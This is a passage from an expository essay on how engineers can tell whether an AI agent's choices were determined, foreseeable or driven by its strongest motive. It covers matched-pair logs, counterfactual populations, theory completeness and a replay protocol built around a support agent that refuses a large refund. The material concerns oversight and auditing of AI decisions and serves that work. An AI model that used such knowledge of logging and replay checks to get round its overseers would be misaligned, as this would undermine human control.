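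The more features the engineer records, the fewer matches she finds. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, so a log of 10,000 requests spread evenly across them would contain about ten of each. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, and the same log would contain about 48 matching pairs. If she recorded every detail, no two occasions would match, and she would again have one outcome for each.

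### Judging one agent by others

An engineer with a record of only one choice has no pairs of choices to compare, but she may know how similar agents behave. Déletang and colleagues considered an unknown agent that entered a room through the only open gate and took a red reward instead of a green one. They asked what it would have done if the gate to another, identical room had been open instead.

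They trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Each type took its own colour about 99.6 per cent of the time. After seeing the agent take a red reward, they could therefore be 99.6 per cent sure that it preferred red. The probability that it would also have taken red in the other room was

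$$0.996\times 0.996+0.004\times 0.004\approx 0.992$$

The second product covers the unlikely case in which the agent preferred green but would have taken red by mistake both times. The calculation treats mistakes in the two rooms as independent, so it predicts what such an agent would do on a new occasion, without keeping the noise from the original one.

The answer also depends on the population. If only one agent in a hundred preferred red, then after the same observation the unknown agent would be only 72 per cent likely to prefer it, and the probability of red in the other room would fall to 71 per cent. If some agents always took the reward nearest the gate, the calculation would have to include them as a third type. Déletang and colleagues say that nobody can make meaningful claims about what the agent would have done without a suitable population for comparison, and that even with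 one, the claims cannot be verified empirically.

Wang and colleagues found similar preferences across language models, so an engineer can start from a population of models. But GPT-6.1 Astra behaved differently from its predecessor, which is a reason not to rely on that population too much.

### Ignorance or chance?

If a forecaster predicts an agent's choices imperfectly, she may have a poor theory, she may be missing information, or the choices may be partly random. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to separate the first of these from the other two. They call a theory complete if it captures all the variation that anyone could predict from the features it uses. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives the measure as a formula. Writing *e* for the average error of a forecast,

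$$\text{completeness}=\frac{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{theory}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{best}}}$$

The baseline is a naive forecast, and "best" means the best possible forecast from the same features. If the support agent grants half of all requests, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster's theory has an error of 0.13, and the matched pairs show that the best possible error is 0.09, the theory's completeness is 0.12/0.16, or 75 per cent. A better theory could remove another 0.04 without any new information. Removing the last 0.09 would require new features, if it is possible at all.

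Fudenberg and colleagues contrast stock prices with the motions of planets. The features that astronomers measure predict planetary motion very well. Past prices and returns are only a small part of the information relevant to future prices, so even the best forecast from them has a large error. A theory of stock prices could therefore be complete and still predict badly.

According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), several economic theories are nearly complete for the data researchers have tested them on. These include theories of how people value simple lotteries and of how often they cooperate, on average, in a repeated game. This is good evidence that the theories miss no important regularity in the features they use, but not that the choices were determined. A theory that predicts a 70 per cent cooperation rate can be complete even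 if nobody can tell who will cooperate.

*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) attributes the error that remains after the best forecast to the limits of the features. The engineer can test this by adding a feature. Suppose she adds the time of day to her records of the support agent, and the best possible error falls from 0.09 to 0.05. Then at least 0.04 of the error that had looked like chance came from missing information, perhaps because the server was busier in the afternoon. She should measure the improvement on held-out choices, since extra features nearly always improve the fit to the data used to build the model.

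If new features stop improving an observer's predictions, she can't conclude that the remaining error is chance. In the sorting example at temperature 1, someone who knows the exact prompt and weights still has a squared error of about 0.197. Only knowing the state of the random number generator would remove that error. An observer without that knowledge might study the tasks for years, find no improvement, and wrongly become confident that the choices were random.

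A falling error is more informative, but it doesn't show that the error will reach zero. Similarly, the grains of dust that Hume's watchmaker had found in stopped watches didn't show that every stoppage has a cause.

### Comparing two decision-makers

Sometimes an observer can compare a choice only with the advice of someone who would have chosen differently. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether the observer can tell which of two agents is better informed when nobody sees the result of the option not taken. His main example is a government and an opposition. This tests knowledge rather than determinism, but it shows how much a long record of choices can leave unresolved.

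In one of his examples, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between a safe project worth 2 and a risky project worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The risky project is better when its chance of success is above one half. Before each choice, an adviser recommends one of the projects. The table describes two worlds, one where the adviser knows more and one where the decision-maker does.

| Share of rounds | Decision-maker takes | Adviser recommends | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the decision-maker knows more |
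|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Safe | Safe | 0 | 40% |
| One third | Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

When the adviser and the decision-maker disagree, the adviser is right in one world and the decision-maker in the other. The worlds differ only when the decision-maker takes the safe project, and then nobody learns how the risky one would have turned out. An observer therefore sees the same choices, recommendations and results, with the same frequencies, in both worlds. If both agents simply act on their best judgment, no amount of data can show which one knows more.

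An observer can find out which agent is better informed if both agents care only about passing the test and choose at the same moment. In Babichenko's test, the decision-maker tries to choose the same option as the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. The decision-maker gains points equal to the value of its chosen option if the two match, and otherwise loses that value divided by the number of other options. In the long run, the better-informed agent can guarantee a win.

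However, the test makes the decisions worse. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other is worth 1. To avoid being predictable, the decision-maker takes the better option only one time in ten. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test that averages a score over rounds can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half.

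No such test works in general if one agent sees the other's choice before choosing. One does work when the choice is between a safe and a risky option and the adviser goes first. A better-informed decision-maker can then take the risky option whenever the adviser is wrong to reject it, and everyone sees the result. If the decision-maker goes first, she can take the safe option, and the adviser cannot prove that she was wrong.

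These results depend on the agents revealing only their choices. If both agents must also forecast the result of the option taken, the observer can compare their squared errors, and over many rounds the better-informed agent will have the lower average error. This is a strong practical reason for anyone overseeing an AI system to collect forecasts as well as decisions.

### A protocol for one consequential choice

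Suppose the support agent from Hydari and Iqbal's example refuses a £40,000 refund, and the customer goes out of business. The company wants to know whether the agent had to refuse, whether its strongest motive led it to refuse, and whether anyone could have foreseen the refusal.

The engineer can answer these questions well only if the company kept a detailed log. The log should contain the exact text the model received, including documents and tool results, and the versions of the weights, software and hardware. It should also record the decoder's settings, the logits and random number at every token, the batch size, and the time of each tool's response. Saving the randomness takes little space. Chatzi and colleagues point out that in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the random number generator's state is only 16 numbers per generated token, whereas the Gumbel noise has one number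 for every token in the vocabulary.

Refusal had the lowest logit (−1.0) of the agent's four possible actions and a probability of 0.019, so only random numbers of 0.981 or higher would select it. A logged draw of 0.985, for example, would result in refusal.

The engineer first restores everything, including that draw, and replays the choice 300 times. If the agent refuses every time, the log is probably complete and the system is repeatable under those conditions. She then repeats the test at different server loads, because a change in the arithmetic that lowered the probability of refusal from 0.019 to below 0.015 would change the outcome. If some replays differ, she should find out why before going further, because she can't trust any later step that reuses the draw.

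Next she runs 1,000 replays with new seeds, and the agent refuses about 19 times. Without the generator's state, nobody could have predicted this refusal, and the best guess would have been an order lookup. But the company could have foreseen that the agent would refuse about one in 50 such requests. That may have been reason enough to require a person's approval for a £40,000 claim.

If the logits measure the strength of the agent's motives, the strongest motive did not determine its choice, because the agent refused and the motive to refuse was the weakest of the four.

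To find out what contributed to the refusal, she keeps the draw fixed and changes one thing at a time. Suppose the prompt included a warning that fraud had increased that month, and removing it lowers the logit for refusal to −2.0. The probability of refusal falls to 0.007, so only draws of 0.993 and above now select it. With the draw of 0.985, the agent asks the customer a question instead. The warning therefore made the difference this time, although refusal was unlikely with or without it. Because there are four options, she has to use the decoder the company was running, with the actions in their original order.

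Many agents reason at length before they act, so she should also start replays from several points in the reasoning. If the agent refuses in 2 per cent of replays from the beginning, but in 90 per cent of those that start after it has written "this looks like fraud", then the choice was mostly settled once it had written that sentence. She can examine that sentence's tokens in the same way as the final choice.

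| Step | What to keep and what to vary | Which claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Keep everything, including the random numbers | Determinism |
| Replay under other conditions | Keep the random numbers and vary the server load | Determinism, and whether the log is complete |
| Replay with new seeds | Keep the text and weights, and vary the random numbers | Foreseeability, for someone without the generator's state |
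| Comparison of logits | Compare the chosen action's score with the others before the draw | Motive determination, if logits are motives |
| Single changes | Keep the random numbers and vary one part of the prompt | Motive determination, by showing what the choice depended on |
| Sealed forecasts | Compare forecasts made before the choice with what the agent did | Foreseeability, for each forecaster |

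The company has to collect the sealed forecasts before the agent acts. One forecaster might use utilities fitted to the agent's earlier choices, and another might use the record of the previous version. If the first gave refusal a probability of 2 per cent and the second gave it 10 per cent, this refusal favours the second, but a single case is weak evidence. The company should therefore also ask for forecasts of many ordinary requests, so that it knows which forecaster to trust on the next expensive request.
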